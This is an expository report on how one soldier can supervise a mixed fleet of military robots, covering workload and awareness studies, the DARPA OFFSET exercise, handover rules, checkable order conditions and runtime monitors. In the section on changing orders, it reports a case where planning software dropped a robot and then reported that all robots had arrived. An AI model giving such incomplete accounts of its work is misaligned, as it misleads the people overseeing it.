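Another method is to add a second task and see how much capacity is left for it. In *Gaze-Assisted Supervisory Control for Lunar Robotic Arm Teleoperation Under Concurrent Monitoring* (2026), 16 people placed objects with a robotic arm while also doing a monitoring task. The monitoring slowed them down less when they could direct the arm partly with their eyes than when they used a joystick, and their average TLX score was 18 instead of 33. The two measures agreed, which makes the result more convincing.

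The second task could be one that soldiers already have, such as answering routine radio calls. A slow answer suggests that the sergeant is overloaded, but a sergeant who can still listen and talk may answer quickly without looking at the screen that shows G2 crossing the stream. An artificial second task adds to the workload it measures, so it should be used only in training.

Body sensors work continuously and don't interrupt anyone. *Design and Evaluation of a Collaborative Teleoperation Interface for Multi-Operator Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) recorded blinking, face temperature and the skin's electrical response alongside the TLX. *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex scenarios* (2026) tracked heart rate and skin response while people directed a swarm through a language model. As one would expect of a supervisor, these people were under less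 pressure while the robots' plans ran without help, and more when a plan failed and they had to go back to the model. However, heat, fear and a run to the vehicle can also raise a heart rate.

### Workload is not awareness

A workload score can't show whether a supervisor knows where the robots are. If the sergeant doesn't notice that G2 has crossed the stream, workload and situation awareness may both be low. Cummings and Mitchell point out that awareness can fall when people have too much to do, because tasks compete for attention, and when they have too little, because they get bored and complacent.

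Researchers can test situation awareness by pausing a simulation to ask factual questions, such as which robot is closest to its boundary, as in the *FleetScape* experiment, or by asking people to rate their own awareness afterwards. The usual rating form, the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), asks how demanding the situation was, how much attention the person had to give and how well they understood it. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier comparison in which the questions asked during pauses measured what people knew, while SART was closer to how confident they felt, so a sergeant who was confident but wrong about G2 could still score well on SART.

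One experiment, which recruited participants in the summer of 2025, used SART and the TLX to compare visual and vibrating alerts. Eighteen students and research staff monitored one simulated car or drone at a time while up to three other vehicles converged on it. They had camera views, a vest with 40 small vibrating motors that indicated where each hazard was, or both. They then reported how many hazards there had been, where and in what order.

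| | Cameras only | Vest only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness, car | 21.3 | 23.7 | 25.5 |
| Awareness, drone | 16.0 | 21.5 | 21.5 |
| Workload, car | 4.7 | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| Workload, drone | 5.4 | 5.5 | 5.8 |

Compared with cameras only, the vest alone raised awareness scores by 0.77 standard deviations and the combination by 0.80, both fairly large effects. The type of alert accounted for about 36% of the variation in awareness, after setting other effects aside (a partial eta squared of 0.355). Monitoring a drone was more work than monitoring a car, also a large difference (0.598). The alerts made no significant difference to workload, but with 18 people the study had little chance of detecting a small one.

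The SART awareness score adds attention and understanding and subtracts demand, so a harder task lowers the score even if people know just as much. With cameras only, the score fell by 5.3 points from car to drone. Higher demand lowered it by 5.6 points and poorer understanding by 2.1, while greater reported attention raised it by 2.4. The drop therefore mostly reflects the harder drone task, which had 14 possible hazard positions compared with the car's eight. The published results cover only the ratings, not whether people reported the hazards correctly.

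A vibrating alert looks worth trying on the patrol to draw the sergeant's attention from one robot to another. The experiment doesn't show that a soldier could tell eight robots' alerts apart.

### Too little work

Giving a supervisor fewer robots doesn't always help. In *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues (2013) had people supervise simulated vehicles for four hours, with something to do only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. Participants were distracted almost half the time. MIT News' *Driving drones can be a drag* reports that each person supervised four aircraft, and that people checked their phones, read or got up for snacks. The work required their attention 5% of the time, but they kept themselves busy for 11%.

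Participants could perform well despite frequent distraction. The top scorer concentrated for most of the session, but the runner-up scored only 1% less while distracted for almost a third of it, because he returned his attention to the task at regular intervals. Four of the five best performers were distracted for more than a third of the time. Reaction times to system-generated events tended to fall over the four hours.

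A robot wading into a stream may not generate an event, though. Regular checks work only if they are frequent enough, and G2 reached the water in just 200 seconds. People are also less likely to notice rarer problems.

Giving a bored supervisor made-up work can also hurt performance. *Assessing the impact of low workload in supervisory control of networked unmanned vehicles*, an MIT master's thesis, found that busier participants were better at finding and destroying targets but interfered with the automation's tracking. In *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control* (2013), Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues gave each participant one four-hour session with sound alerts and one without. The alerts seemed to help people who were often distracted, but possibly not those who could keep concentrating.

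### The OFFSET field exercise

The best field evidence on workload comes from OFFSET, a DARPA programme on robot swarms for fighting in cities. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) studied one team at the programme's final exercise, held in a mock town at Fort Campbell in November 2021. They conclude emphatically that one person can supervise 100 robots of different types.

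Two commanders mostly took turns. The one on duty wore a virtual-reality headset in a room without a view of the robots, and launched prepared group manoeuvres or created new ones. Shifts lasted from one hour to three and a half hours. The data cover twelve shifts, including four held in a hotel conference room with only simulated robots because of rain. On the main days in the mock town, a lone commander had between 81 and 93 real ground vehicles and drones, and simulated ones brought the total to 100. In the last shift, the team set out 140 real vehicles, but the two commanders shared control of them.

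The researchers divided workload into five components: cognitive, visual, auditory, speech and physical. A chest strap measured heart rate, breathing and posture, while a microphone picked up speech and a meter recorded noise. Every five seconds, software combined the components into a score out of 100. A score of 60 or more counted as overload, and 25 or less as underload.

Visual work is probably the most important component of workload for someone watching a map full of robots, but the study couldn't measure it because an eye tracker wouldn't fit with the headset. Itınstead used an average from a model of a person supervising one drone, and did the same for speech in half of the shifts. The noise meter also kept failing, and those gaps were filled with random values in a realistic range.

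Of 12,181 usable workload estimates, 377 were overload and none were underload. The paper gives the overload share as 3.2%, which is 377 divided by the 11,804 normal estimates. Overload made up 3.1% of all estimates, or about half an hour in 17 hours.

That half hour of overload came in bursts. On 16 November, the commander had to keep as many vehicles moving as possible while important visitors watched, and 16% of the workload estimates in the first 35 minutes indicated overload. The longest burst, on the following day, lasted four minutes and fifteen seconds. A burst that long matters far more than the average to a commander on a six-minute patrol.

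The commanders were overloaded mostly when something went wrong. On the visitors' day, the commander was sorting out vehicles that had blocked one another and working out which had been disabled by simulated enemies. The next day's long period of overload came as the communications network kept failing and the commander's new instructions didn't go through. Later in that shift, drones began falling out of the sky in high wind while the commander had no position data and colleagues were asking for the drones back. Both commanders said that picking vehicles one by one and talking to people outside the headset were hard work. One described having to pick only simulated drones from a launch area where a mistake could have endangered the safety crew. The commander also described "flying blind" at another point, when positions on the map were at least half a minute out of date.

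The commander directed the swarm alone, but several other people supported it. Safety spotters stood in the field, and others changed batteries and revived disabled drones. One colleague ran the software that passed orders to the vehicles, a team leader gave instructions, and the experimenter relayed radio messages. A sergeant in a vehicle would have to take on some of this work or manage without it.

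Adams and colleagues logged manoeuvres, active vehicles and blockages. They didn't record how often a robot departed from its order or how long the commander took to notice. The exercise therefore shows that a commander can keep a swarm working on a mission with a mostly tolerable workload, but not that the commander knew whether every robot was obeying.

The workload figures could be too high or too low. At the start of the visitors' shift, the commander rated physical workload at 18 out of 100 and stress at 83.5, while the sensor-based estimate of physical workload was 61. The software had apparently counted a heart rate raised by stress as physical exertion, so some of the overload may have been stress. The figures could also be too low because visual workload was entered as a fixed average, which doesn't rise when the screen gets crowded.

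The software's workload score can't fall either, so the absence of underload is unconvincing. During the final shift, one commander had nothing to do while waiting for the other to launch the mission, yet the software scored that minute at 36, well inside the normal range. The commander's own stress rating was 67, so the wait wasn't relaxing, but it wasn't normal work. The ratings also had gaps. During a workload peak at 12:40 the previous day, the researchers were distracted and missed the planned questions.

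Two commanders are too few to represent soldiers, and both had helped to build the system. They had been on the project for four years and used its interface for three to eight hours a week. The targets were also unusually easy to identify because they were printed square codes, which the robots' cameras matched to a list. A commander didn't have to decide whether a blurred shape was a military truck. The researchers expect that real recognition errors or live video could raise workload. OFFSET is good evidence that expert developers with plenty of help can direct a large swarm, but it gives little indication of how many robots a newly trained sergeant can check.

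### When the number of robots changes

The number of robots a supervisor oversees can change during a mission, because robots break down, join late or are handed over to a colleague. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the change itself affects workload. Its 34 participants, recruited online, watched seven-second clips of drones in four colours flying across a map. In each clip, one drone vanished. Participants named its colour, which they had a one-in-four chance of guessing correctly, and rated their workload from 1 to 7.

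In the first study, 16 people watched clips showing between 4 and 20 drones, and the number stayed the same or changed by two from one clip to the next. Compared with when the number had stayed constant, people generally rated their workload the same or lower after an increase, and the same or higher after a decrease. Accuracy hardly depended on the direction of the change.

In the second study, 18 people supervised between 8 and 24 drones, and the number of drones changed by up to 16. Changes of four gave a similar pattern, though decreases had a weaker effect. With changes of eight, the differences in workload disappeared and accuracy changed instead, falling after an increase and rising after a decrease.

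Hunt and colleagues think that small increases in the number of drones let people adjust gradually, that some workload lingers after small decreases, and that a large change shocks people into starting afresh. The last claim is the least secure, because they had predicted that larger jumps would move workload further from normal, and the opposite happened. A simpler explanation for the small changes is that people may have repeated something close to their previous rating until the number of drones was obviously different. The paper gives averages and standard errors without significance tests, which isn't enough to settle this.

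The participants only watched, with no orders to enforce and no robots to help, and the researchers acknowledge that software could do most of this monitoring. Still, the results are a reason to interpret the next workload rating cautiously after the sergeant goes from eight robots to six. If the rating is still high, that alone doesn't prove that the handover failed.

### When to hand over a robot

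A workable scheme needs a second soldier who can see the same map, and it should use measures that don't depend on the sergeant noticing a problem. The scheme below would suit the patrol. Its 70% limit comes from the studies of busy time, and the other limits are starting values for a unit to adjust in training.

| What to record | How often | What should lead to a handover |
|---|---|---|
| Time each message has waited, including position reports near a limit | Continuously | Over a minute: the second soldier answers it. Twice in five minutes: the second soldier takes over that robot |
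| Sergeant's busy time | Continuously, averaged over five minutes | More than 70% |
| Spoken workload rating, 1 to 7 | Every ten minutes | 6 or 7, or no answer within 20 seconds |
| Awareness question, such as "Which robot is nearest its limit?" | Every ten minutes | Two wrong answers in a row |
| Heart rate | Continuously, in training | None on its own |
| TLX | After each exercise | None; use it to compare screens and team sizes |

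Waiting time comes first because it gives the earliest warning. G2's report arrived at 05:52. If the sergeant hadn't dealt with it by 05:53, the second soldier would step in while G2 was still about 140 metres from the stream. Busy time averaged over five minutes might not pass 70% until 05:57, when G2 could already have crossed the stream.

However, the sergeant shouldn't lose a robot because of a single long wait. In the queueing model for eight robots, about one request in eleven waits for more than a minute, or one every six or seven minutes even on an ordinary day. If every such wait led to a full handover, robots would be reassigned repeatedly.

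The two soldiers should agree before the mission which robots to hand over first. Unarmed robots with simple tasks are the best candidates, and D3, with its weak battery, is easier to explain in one sentence than G3. The sergeant should hand over an armed robot only between attack decisions, and both soldiers should say aloud who now has it.

The second soldier also needs spare capacity. In *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation*, Genua, Boguslavskii and Li (2026) tested software that assigns each robot failure to a person based on the person's skill, the person's current workload and the urgency of the problem. Robots stood idle for significantly less time than when the software assigned failures at random. The work concerned care robots, but the same three considerations apply here.

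After handing over two of the eight robots, the sergeant should be busy less than half of the time. Once that has held for ten minutes, the sergeant could take the robots back one at a time. If busy time stays below about 10% for half an hour, the sergeant probably needs more frequent awareness questions, a break or one of the robots back, and certainly does not need to hand over another.

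## Giving orders that can be checked

A handover scheme that reacts to position reports near a limit works only if someone has given the control station those limits. The patrol has to be watching the crossroads from the tree line by 06:10. Suppose that at that time G2 is at its post among the trees with a bush in front of its camera. It is hard to say whether G2 has followed the order, because the order has more than one requirement.

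### Instruction, purpose and standing rules

G2 has met the literal instruction, which covers where it should be and when. But the commander's purpose was to see who uses the crossroads, and G2 is not helping with that. If it had stopped 40 metres short, in a gap with a clear view, it would have served the purpose despite breaking the instruction. Standing rules, such as the rules of engagement, also apply whether or not the order repeats them. A unit might also have a rule that one robot always guards the way out.

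Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues (2026), in *A Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration*, simulated a military checkpoint where small language models turned commands into robot movements. One command was to send everything to the east gate immediately, although a standing rule required at least one robot at each gate. Some models obeyed the command and left other gates uncovered. Strict scoring counted this as a failure, but a more lenient score could accept it. One model succeeded on 80% of missions by the lenient score and 70% by the strict one. The robots' behavior was the same under both scores, so the difference of one mission out of ten came only from the definition of success.

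A robot shouldn't decide by itself what to do when an order conflicts with a rule. If the sergeant sends all eight robots to the tree line and a rule keeps one at the exit, the software should hold that robot back and show the sergeant why. To do this, the software needs compliance conditions, which are statements, derived from the order, that someone can test as true or false during the mission.

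### The patrol's order, line by line

Suppose the commander also wants the patrol to keep watching until 06:40 and to remain unseen. The sergeant might translate the order like this:

| Order | Condition | Data that tests it | Tolerance | Response if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be in position at the tree line by 06:10 | Each ground robot is within 10 metres of its post from 06:10 to 06:40 | Position reports | One minute late | Tell the commander which robot is missing |
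| Watch the crossroads | At least one live picture shows the whole crossroads from 06:10 to 06:40 | Video, with the time of each frame | Gaps of up to 30 seconds | Move the nearest robot with a clear view |
| Don't cross the stream on the way | No ground robot comes within 15 metres of the bank before reaching its post | Position reports every five seconds, and the stream on the map | None beyond the 15 metres | The robot stops and alerts the sergeant |
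| Don't fire without approval | Every shot matches an approval for that gun and that target | Weapon and approval logs | None | The gun stays locked |
| Remain unseen | No direct test | Partial signs only | The sergeant's judgment | Stop moving and ask the commander |

The 15-metre margin combines three allowances of 5 metres each. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (Brown and Adams, 2023) gives a satellite-positioning error of up to 5 metres for the small vehicles in the OFFSET exercises. G2 can travel another 5 metres between reports, and the last 5 metres cover stopping distance and map errors. If the only usable path runs 8 metres from the bank, the condition will trigger an alarm on every trip. The sergeant then needs better position data or the commander's agreement to a smaller margin.

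Writing the table also brings up questions for the commander. The stream condition mentions only ground robots, because the sergeant has assumed that drones may fly over the water. "On the way" might allow a robot to enter the stream once it has reached its post, though the commander probably didn't intend that.

A condition can also be unknown. Assuming that G4 never goes faster than a metre a second, it may have moved up to 40 metres after 40 seconds without a report. If its last report put it more than 55 metres from the bank, it can't have reached the 15-metre line yet. Otherwise the screen should show the condition as unknown, even if no alarm has come in.

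An alert after a robot fires is useless, so the software has to keep the weapon locked unless the condition is met. The time and area limits that Directive 3000.09 sets for attacks would need their own rows.

"Remain unseen" is hard to turn into a checkable order because the sergeant can't observe what the enemy has noticed. The sergeant can list conditions that make detection less likely, such as staying below the skyline, keeping lights off and keeping drones at least 300 metres from the road. However, a robot that meets them all can still be seen by a farmer at a window, and one that breaks a condition can go unnoticed. The screen should therefore report only whether each condition is met, such as "below skyline: yes", and let the sergeant judge whether the robot is unseen.

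### One condition in formal notation

Ordinary sentences can be too ambiguous for software, so engineers often write conditions in signal temporal logic, a notation for statements about measurements over time. To reduce ambiguity, *VernaCopter* (2024) translated a person's spoken-language request into this notation before planning the drone's flight.

Let time start at 05:50 and run in seconds, so that 06:10 is 1,200 and 06:40 is 3,000. Let s be G2's distance from the stream and p its distance from its post, both in metres. A first attempt might be:

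□[0, 1200] (s ≥ 15) ∧ ◇[0, 1200] (p ≤ 10)

The square means "always during this period", the diamond means "at least once during this period", and ∧ means "and". So G2 must stay at least 15 metres from the stream until 06:10, and must come within 10 metres of its post at least once.

The second half is wrong. G2 could touch its post at 06:02, drive off, and still satisfy the formula. The sergeant wants it there for the whole watch:

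□[0, 1200] (s ≥ 15) ∧ □[1200, 3000] (p ≤ 10)

The notation also gives a score for how close a robot came to failing, which *Ensuring Reliable Robot Task Performance through Probabilistic Rare-Event Verification and Synthesis* (2023) calls robustness. If G2 never gets closer to the stream than 22 metres, it has 7 metres to spare. If it strays at most 6 metres from its post during the watch, it has 4 metres to spare. The score for the whole condition is the smaller number, 4. If G2 had come as close as 9 metres to the stream, the score would have been −6. Any negative score means the robot breached the condition.

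Showing the sergeant the formula and asking whether it is right would be a mistake. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people, some of them experts, whether sets of such conditions would always let a simulated team win a game of capture the flag. They were right 45% of the time. Half of the sets were valid, so approving all of them would have scored about 50%. People leaned towards approving, and when a set allowed the team to lose, they were wrong more often than right. They were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. Replacing the symbols with indented English or a decision tree made no significant difference. In a follow-up, Hurley et al. (2024) found 65% accuracy, and neither active learning nor feedback improved it significantly.

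People may do better with examples. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026), the user only marks example runs as acceptable or not, and each answer eliminates every candidate formula that disagrees with it. For instance, the control station could show the sergeant a route on which G2 crosses the stream by a footbridge. If the sergeant rejects that route, the software can discard every version of the condition that bans only wading. Even people trained in logic find examples useful. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) reports that its authors corrected their formulas with the help of a tool that displays examples.

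### Three ways to give the order

The sergeant could enter the patrol's order in any of these ways:

| Method | What the sergeant enters | What the software decides | What most needs checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A waypoint for each robot | Eight posts, plus turning points that avoid the stream | The path between points | Whether paths cross each other or a limit |
| A play for the group | "Watch area", the crossroads, the tree line, 06:10 | Which robots go, where each one stands, their routes | Whether it chose suitable robots and applied the stream limit |
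| Speech or text | One or two sentences | All of the above, and what the sentences mean | Whether it found the right places and kept every limit |

Waypoints leave the least to interpretation, but the sergeant has to coordinate the robots. *Integrating Human-Robot Teaming Dynamics into Mission Planning Tools for Transparent Tactics*, by Aldridge, Errico and colleagues, describes a pilot study at West Point, the US military academy. In the study, 22 cadets, staff and faculty moved four simulated robots across a field in a wedge formation. The plan had three phase lines, which are map lines used to coordinate units. At each line, participants radioed a superior and waited for permission to go on. Everyone did the mission twice, once with a waypoint for each robot at each line and once with a single waypoint per line for the whole group.

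With individual waypoints, people averaged 9.45 out of 12 for keeping the formation. Eight of them had near-collisions and four had collisions. With the group command, the score was always 12, but only because the software kept the formation automatically. People also answered 93% of questions about the situation correctly with the group command, compared with 88% with individual waypoints, a statistically significant difference. Time and reported workload hardly differed.

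The awareness result is encouraging but weak. The questions had yes-or-no answers, and people using the group command had placed all their waypoints before the robots moved, which left them freer to answer. The mission was also very easy, with flat ground, no enemy and average workload scores below 15 out of 100.

### Plays and the OFFSET dispatcher

OFFSET's orders could do much more than set a shared waypoint. The team that Adams and colleagues studied had a library of plays, which it called tactics, for jobs such as surveying a building, sealing off an area or following someone. The survey play needed four drones with forward-facing cameras for the walls and a fifth with a downward-facing camera for the roof. Software called the dispatcher turned the play into instructions for each vehicle. If the commander didn't name any vehicles, the dispatcher picked the nearest free ones with the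 right equipment. In a news release from Oregon State University, Adams compares the commander to an American football quarterback, who selects a play and makes minor adjustments.

The commander could specify everything, point at a building and accept or change what the menu filled in, or, most quickly, launch the play without further details. Adams and colleagues note that full control takes time. It would make sense for the sergeant to use the quickest option with camera drones and to name the vehicle every time with G3 and G4.

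Plays are a good basis for checking because a unit can write the conditions once and reuse them. The conditions should refer to roles, such as "one drone watches the northern road," rather than to particular drones. OFFSET drones could swap places automatically when a battery ran low, so a condition that named D3 would fail during a swap even if another drone had taken over the watch.

A play doesn't fix the exact route. Brown and Adams explain that each OFFSET vehicle planned its own path with a partly random method, so two runs of the same play could take different paths. The stream therefore has to be in the play as a forbidden area, even if the robots avoided it last time.

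### Speech and text

When the Pentagon launched its contest for an Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, Lieutenant General Frank Donovan said that plain language should replace "clicking through menus", according to the Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026). He also wanted the human to keep a clear understanding of what the system was doing and why. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reports that the Pentagon announced in November that it had advanced the programme. Evaluators have tested entries live, but the Pentagon will not publish the results until the competition ends, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW’s Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead*.

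At least two entries in the Pentagon's drone swarm competition included an OpenAI model. *OpenAI voice technology picked for Pentagon's drone swarm competition* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) cites people familiar with the plans, who said the model would only translate commanders' voice orders into digital instructions and would have no role in targeting or in operating the swarm. A translation error, such as picking the wrong stream, would still change the mission.

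In *Correctness Boundaries of Typed Plans for Natural-Language Robot Fleet Control*, Tuzov, Vizitei and colleagues (2026) had language models turn 44 test commands into plans, five times each. When the models ran on a local computer and could answer freely, between 70% and 87% of the plans passed. The best remote model reached 95%. Forcing the answer into a fixed format helped some models but made others much worse, and one local model's pass rate fell from 87% to 19%.

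Software can reject a malformed plan before any robot moves, so some of the plans that passed matter more than those that failed. One of the tests checked that the right robots had separate destinations, but didn't check the coordinates. In a separate simulation, an operator asked for a column and the model produced a valid plan for robots side by side. The robots formed the wrong shape, and the error became apparent only when the route planner could find no path for that formation.

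*CommandSwarm* (Majeed and Majid, 2026) makes the same distinction between a valid plan and one that follows the order. Its software accepted 72% of the plans written by a small model trained on examples of swarm commands, and 98% when the prompt also contained two worked examples. Acceptance meant that a plan was well formed and used only permitted actions, so a plan to watch the wrong crossroads would pass.

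*From Natural Language Intent to Executable Control* (2026) measured how often workable plans also did what the person had asked. With GPT-5, 91.4% of missions produced a workable plan, and 87.9% produced one that also matched the request. About one workable plan in 26 was therefore wrong, and nothing in the system would have stopped it.

Giving orders a fixed structure seems to help. *Compositional Coordination for Multi-Robot Teams with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a system that first rewrote missions into an expert's template, and succeeded on 100% of basic missions, 93% of those that needed more complex code and 87% of advanced ones. Armies already write orders to a standard format, so this approach would suit them.

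Many of these models are small or outdated, and the best models of late 2026 would probably do better. But a patrol under jamming can't count on reaching a data centre, so small models that fit in a vehicle are still relevant. For now, the safest way to use a language model is probably to have it choose a play and fill in the place, time and limits, so that the sergeant can check the result like any other play.

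### From order to launch

Before anything moves, the software should show the plan back to the sergeant and rehearse it. The sergeant then corrects it and confirms it. The times below are rough estimates for the patrol:

| Step | What it catches | What it can miss | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft the plan | Impossible or malformed instructions | A valid plan for the wrong task | 30 seconds |
| Show it back | A missing robot, a wrong place, a lost limit | Robots that get in each other's way | 80 seconds, or 10 per robot |
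| Rehearse it in simulation | Late arrivals, blocked paths, routes too near the stream | Errors in the map, weather, the enemy | 60 seconds for 20 minutes of movement at 20 times normal speed |
| Correct it and check again | Mistakes that the correction itself introduced | Anything outside the parts checked again | 60 seconds |
| Confirm it | Changes since the last check | Errors the sergeant has already overlooked | 10 seconds |

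That comes to four minutes, which would improve on current practice if the West Point researchers are right that expert programmers take minutes to hours to turn a planning sketch into robot instructions.

Drafting time varies most. Solanki and colleagues' small models took about four to seven seconds from command to completed simulated mission. In Tuzov and colleagues' simulations, language processing averaged between 10 and 51 seconds per mission, including retries. *From Language to Action* (2026) tested a household-style robot assistant in which Claude 4 Sonnet succeeded at every task but took 30 to 150 seconds per request. Turning speech into English text added four or five seconds in Majeed and Majid's tests.

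Soldiers already use a version of the second step with each other in the back-brief, where a person explains the task they have just received. The West Point participants also gave back-briefs. With software, the explanation has to come from the plan that the robots will execute. Tuzov and colleagues' system returned a reply in words alongside a separate plan, so the reply can be correct when the plan is wrong. A map with the stream, the 15-metre line and each robot's post is much harder to misread than a reply in words.

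The display should also list the robots the sergeant asked for and the robots the plan uses. If the software has left out D3 because of its battery, the sergeant can quickly read "eight requested, seven planned, D3 skipped." People readily approved bad conditions in Siu and colleagues' experiment, so an "OK" button is a poor test of attention. It would be better to ask the sergeant which robot passes closest to the stream and unlock the button after a correct answer.

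Rehearsal finds problems that are hard to see on a map. The OFFSET team tested and refined its plans with virtual vehicles before the exercises, partly because dozens of drones leaving one small launch area blocked each other. Routes can vary from run to run, so one rehearsal isn't enough. If a plan sends a robot too close to the stream in one run out of ten, a single rehearsal has a 10% chance of revealing it, while ten rehearsals have a 65% chance (1 − 0.9^10). If a computer can run all ten at once, they take no longer than one.

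However, the simulation uses the same map as the plan. If the software has marked a drainage ditch as the stream, the simulated G2 will avoid the ditch every time. Only someone who knows where the real stream is can catch the mistake, so the sergeant still needs the read-back even when the rehearsal goes well. *Heterogeneous Robot Collaboration in Unstructured Environments with Grounded Generative Intelligence* (2025) similarly found that, in real tasks, automatic checks stopped every physically impossible instruction, but making sure that the instructions served the mission was still an unsolved problem.

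When there isn't time for everything, the sergeant should at least check the limits and the two armed robots, which takes about 20 seconds.

### Changing the order during the mission

At 05:58 the commander radios the patrol to watch from a quarry instead and to be there by 06:20. A robot 100 metres from the stream reaches the 15-metre line in 85 seconds, which may be less time than a language model needs to draft a new plan. So the sergeant should first stop any robot whose old route has become dangerous, using a command that needs no interpretation. OFFSET's commanders could point at a single vehicle and tell it to stop or return, or pick a whole play from a list and end it.

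The sergeant then has to say what happens to each old condition. The post and the deadline change, while the ban on firing without approval stays. The condition about the stream is less clear, because "on the way" now refers to a different route. A sensible rule is that every condition stays in force until someone explicitly withdraws it.

Robots don't all receive a change to an order at the same moment. G4 has been out of contact since before 05:56, so it may still be driving to the tree line under the first order. If each robot reports which version of the order it is following, the station can test G4 against the old conditions and the others against the new ones. Until G4 confirms the change, the sergeant should assume G4 could be in either place.

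Software can also drop part of an order while adapting the plan. In one of Tuzov and colleagues' simulations, the system reported that all robots had arrived when one of the requested robots had never left its starting position. The software had removed that robot during replanning and then checked only the rest. Before reporting arrival, the software should therefore count robots against the original request, unless the sergeant has agreed to leave one out.

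A language model may also lose track of an interrupted task. *MAGMA-Bench* (Bernat, Grard and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on simulated missions with one to three robots. In some missions, instructions changed, actions failed, or an urgent job came up and the model had to return to the first one afterwards. Even the strongest models failed a substantial share of missions without such disturbances, and failed more often with them. If the sergeant pulls D1 off the crossroads to look for G4, the station should keep the unfinished watch on a visible list, with a time by which D1 must go back, rather than rely on the model to keep track of it.

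Commanders can prepare for the most likely changes. An OFFSET mission plan could contain phases that waited for a signal from the commander. If the sergeant had planned and rehearsed the move to the quarry before setting off, the change at 05:58 would have taken one command, and its conditions would already have been in place.

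## Checking during the mission that robots follow the order

After the robots set off, the order's conditions need constant checking. The sergeant can't do this alone because, between requests, the sergeant has only about three seconds a minute for each robot, and each ground robot sends twelve position reports a minute.

Software and the sergeant therefore share the checking. The software tests the conditions whenever new data arrive and ranks the failures by how serious they are and how much time is left. The sergeant inspects the most urgent failure, then corrects the robot, halts it or accepts what it is doing. The software then tests the condition again, because the robot may not have received the correction or may be unable to carry it out.

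### Ranking the failures

At 05:54, before the commander changed the plan, the sergeant's list might look like this:

| Alert | Time left | If nobody acts | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| G2 is 80 metres from the stream and heading for it | 65 seconds until the 15-metre line | It breaks a limit that has no tolerance | Halt it, then correct its route |
| D3's battery is draining fast | 20 minutes | The watch loses a camera at 06:14 | Correct the plan so that another drone takes over |
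| G1 is running 40 seconds late | 16 minutes | Nothing, because the order allows a minute | Accept |

The sergeant has less than the full 65 seconds to start acting. If dealing with G2 takes 20 seconds and G2 needs two seconds to stop, the sergeant has to start by about 05:54:43. *RESCUE* (2026), a simulation study of robot monitors, argues more generally that an alarm is useful only while something can still be done, and only if acting is better than carrying on, given how common and how serious failures are.

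Xu and colleagues suggest ranking combined faults above single ones, so a drone with a low battery and no satellite position comes before a drone with only one of those problems. The patrol could likewise rank a robot that is both armed and silent above one that is only armed or only silent.

Halting a robot gives the sergeant more time, but it isn't always safe. G2 might stop on an open bank where anyone can see it, and a hovering drone still uses its battery. When the sergeant accepts a departure from the order, the station should record the reason and an end time, so that "accept" isn't used just to switch off alerts. The sergeant can accept G1's delay because the order allows it, but would have to ask the commander before letting a robot cross the stream.

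### How a runtime monitor works

A runtime monitor is software that tests conditions while the robots are working. *Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2024) describes monitors for the German aircraft maker Volocopter. Each monitor takes in sensor readings, such as altitude, and uses them to compute other values, such as the average altitude over the past minute, which it updates every second. A trigger compares the result with a limit and sends the operator a message if, for example, the average is above 300.

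The monitor would use readings of G2's position and the time to compute the distance to the bank, the speed of approach and the seconds left before G2 reaches the 15-metre line. A monitor that uses only past and current readings raises an alert when G2 reaches the line, at 05:55:05. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), a survey, contrasts this kind with predictive monitors, which also forecast what the robot will do. A predictive monitor with a 60-second forecast raises the alert at 05:54:05.

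Forecasts also cause false alerts. If G2 is going to turn along the bank 30 metres before the water, a monitor that extends G2's current heading in a straight line will raise a false alert. Giving the monitor G2's planned route would prevent this, but the forecast would then be reliable only if G2 follows its plan, which is what the sergeant wants to check.

Some monitors can also block commands. *ROSMonitoring in Action* (Paltrinieri and Ferrando, 2026) presents one for ROS 2, a widely used software platform for robots. In ROS 2, a long task such as driving somewhere starts when one program sends another a goal. The monitor sits between the two programs and can block a goal before it arrives. To stop a task that has already begun, the monitor has to send a cancellation. If it only holds back the progress messages, the robot carries on and the people watching stop getting updates. Clearing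 an alert from a station's screen also has no effect on the robot.

In a test of the monitor, a simulated robot with an arm had to carry a box five metres. After two metres, it received a command to open the gripper. Without the monitor, the robot dropped the box. With it, the gripper stayed shut and the robot kept driving. The driving software and the arm software each worked correctly, but neither had the information to rule out opening the gripper while the robot was driving with the box.

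This checking added roughly 5 to 17 milliseconds to each of the very short tasks in a separate speed test, depending on how much data the task produced. At the largest setting, 400 tasks in a row took 8.8 seconds instead of 0.9. A few milliseconds wouldn't matter to a sergeant who sends a command every few seconds. However, all messages go through one connection one at a time, and the test never ran two tasks at once, so it doesn't show what happens when eight robots send data together. The checker in the test also approved everything automatically, and real conditions would take longer to evaluate.

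### Tests on real robots

Volocopter's project used some of its monitors in test flights of the VoloDrone, a cargo drone that can carry 200 kilograms. One monitor ran in the ground station and checked that the software could always identify the current phase of flight. The project focused mainly on fitting monitors into aircraft development, so it is better evidence that monitors can run during a flight than that they catch failures.

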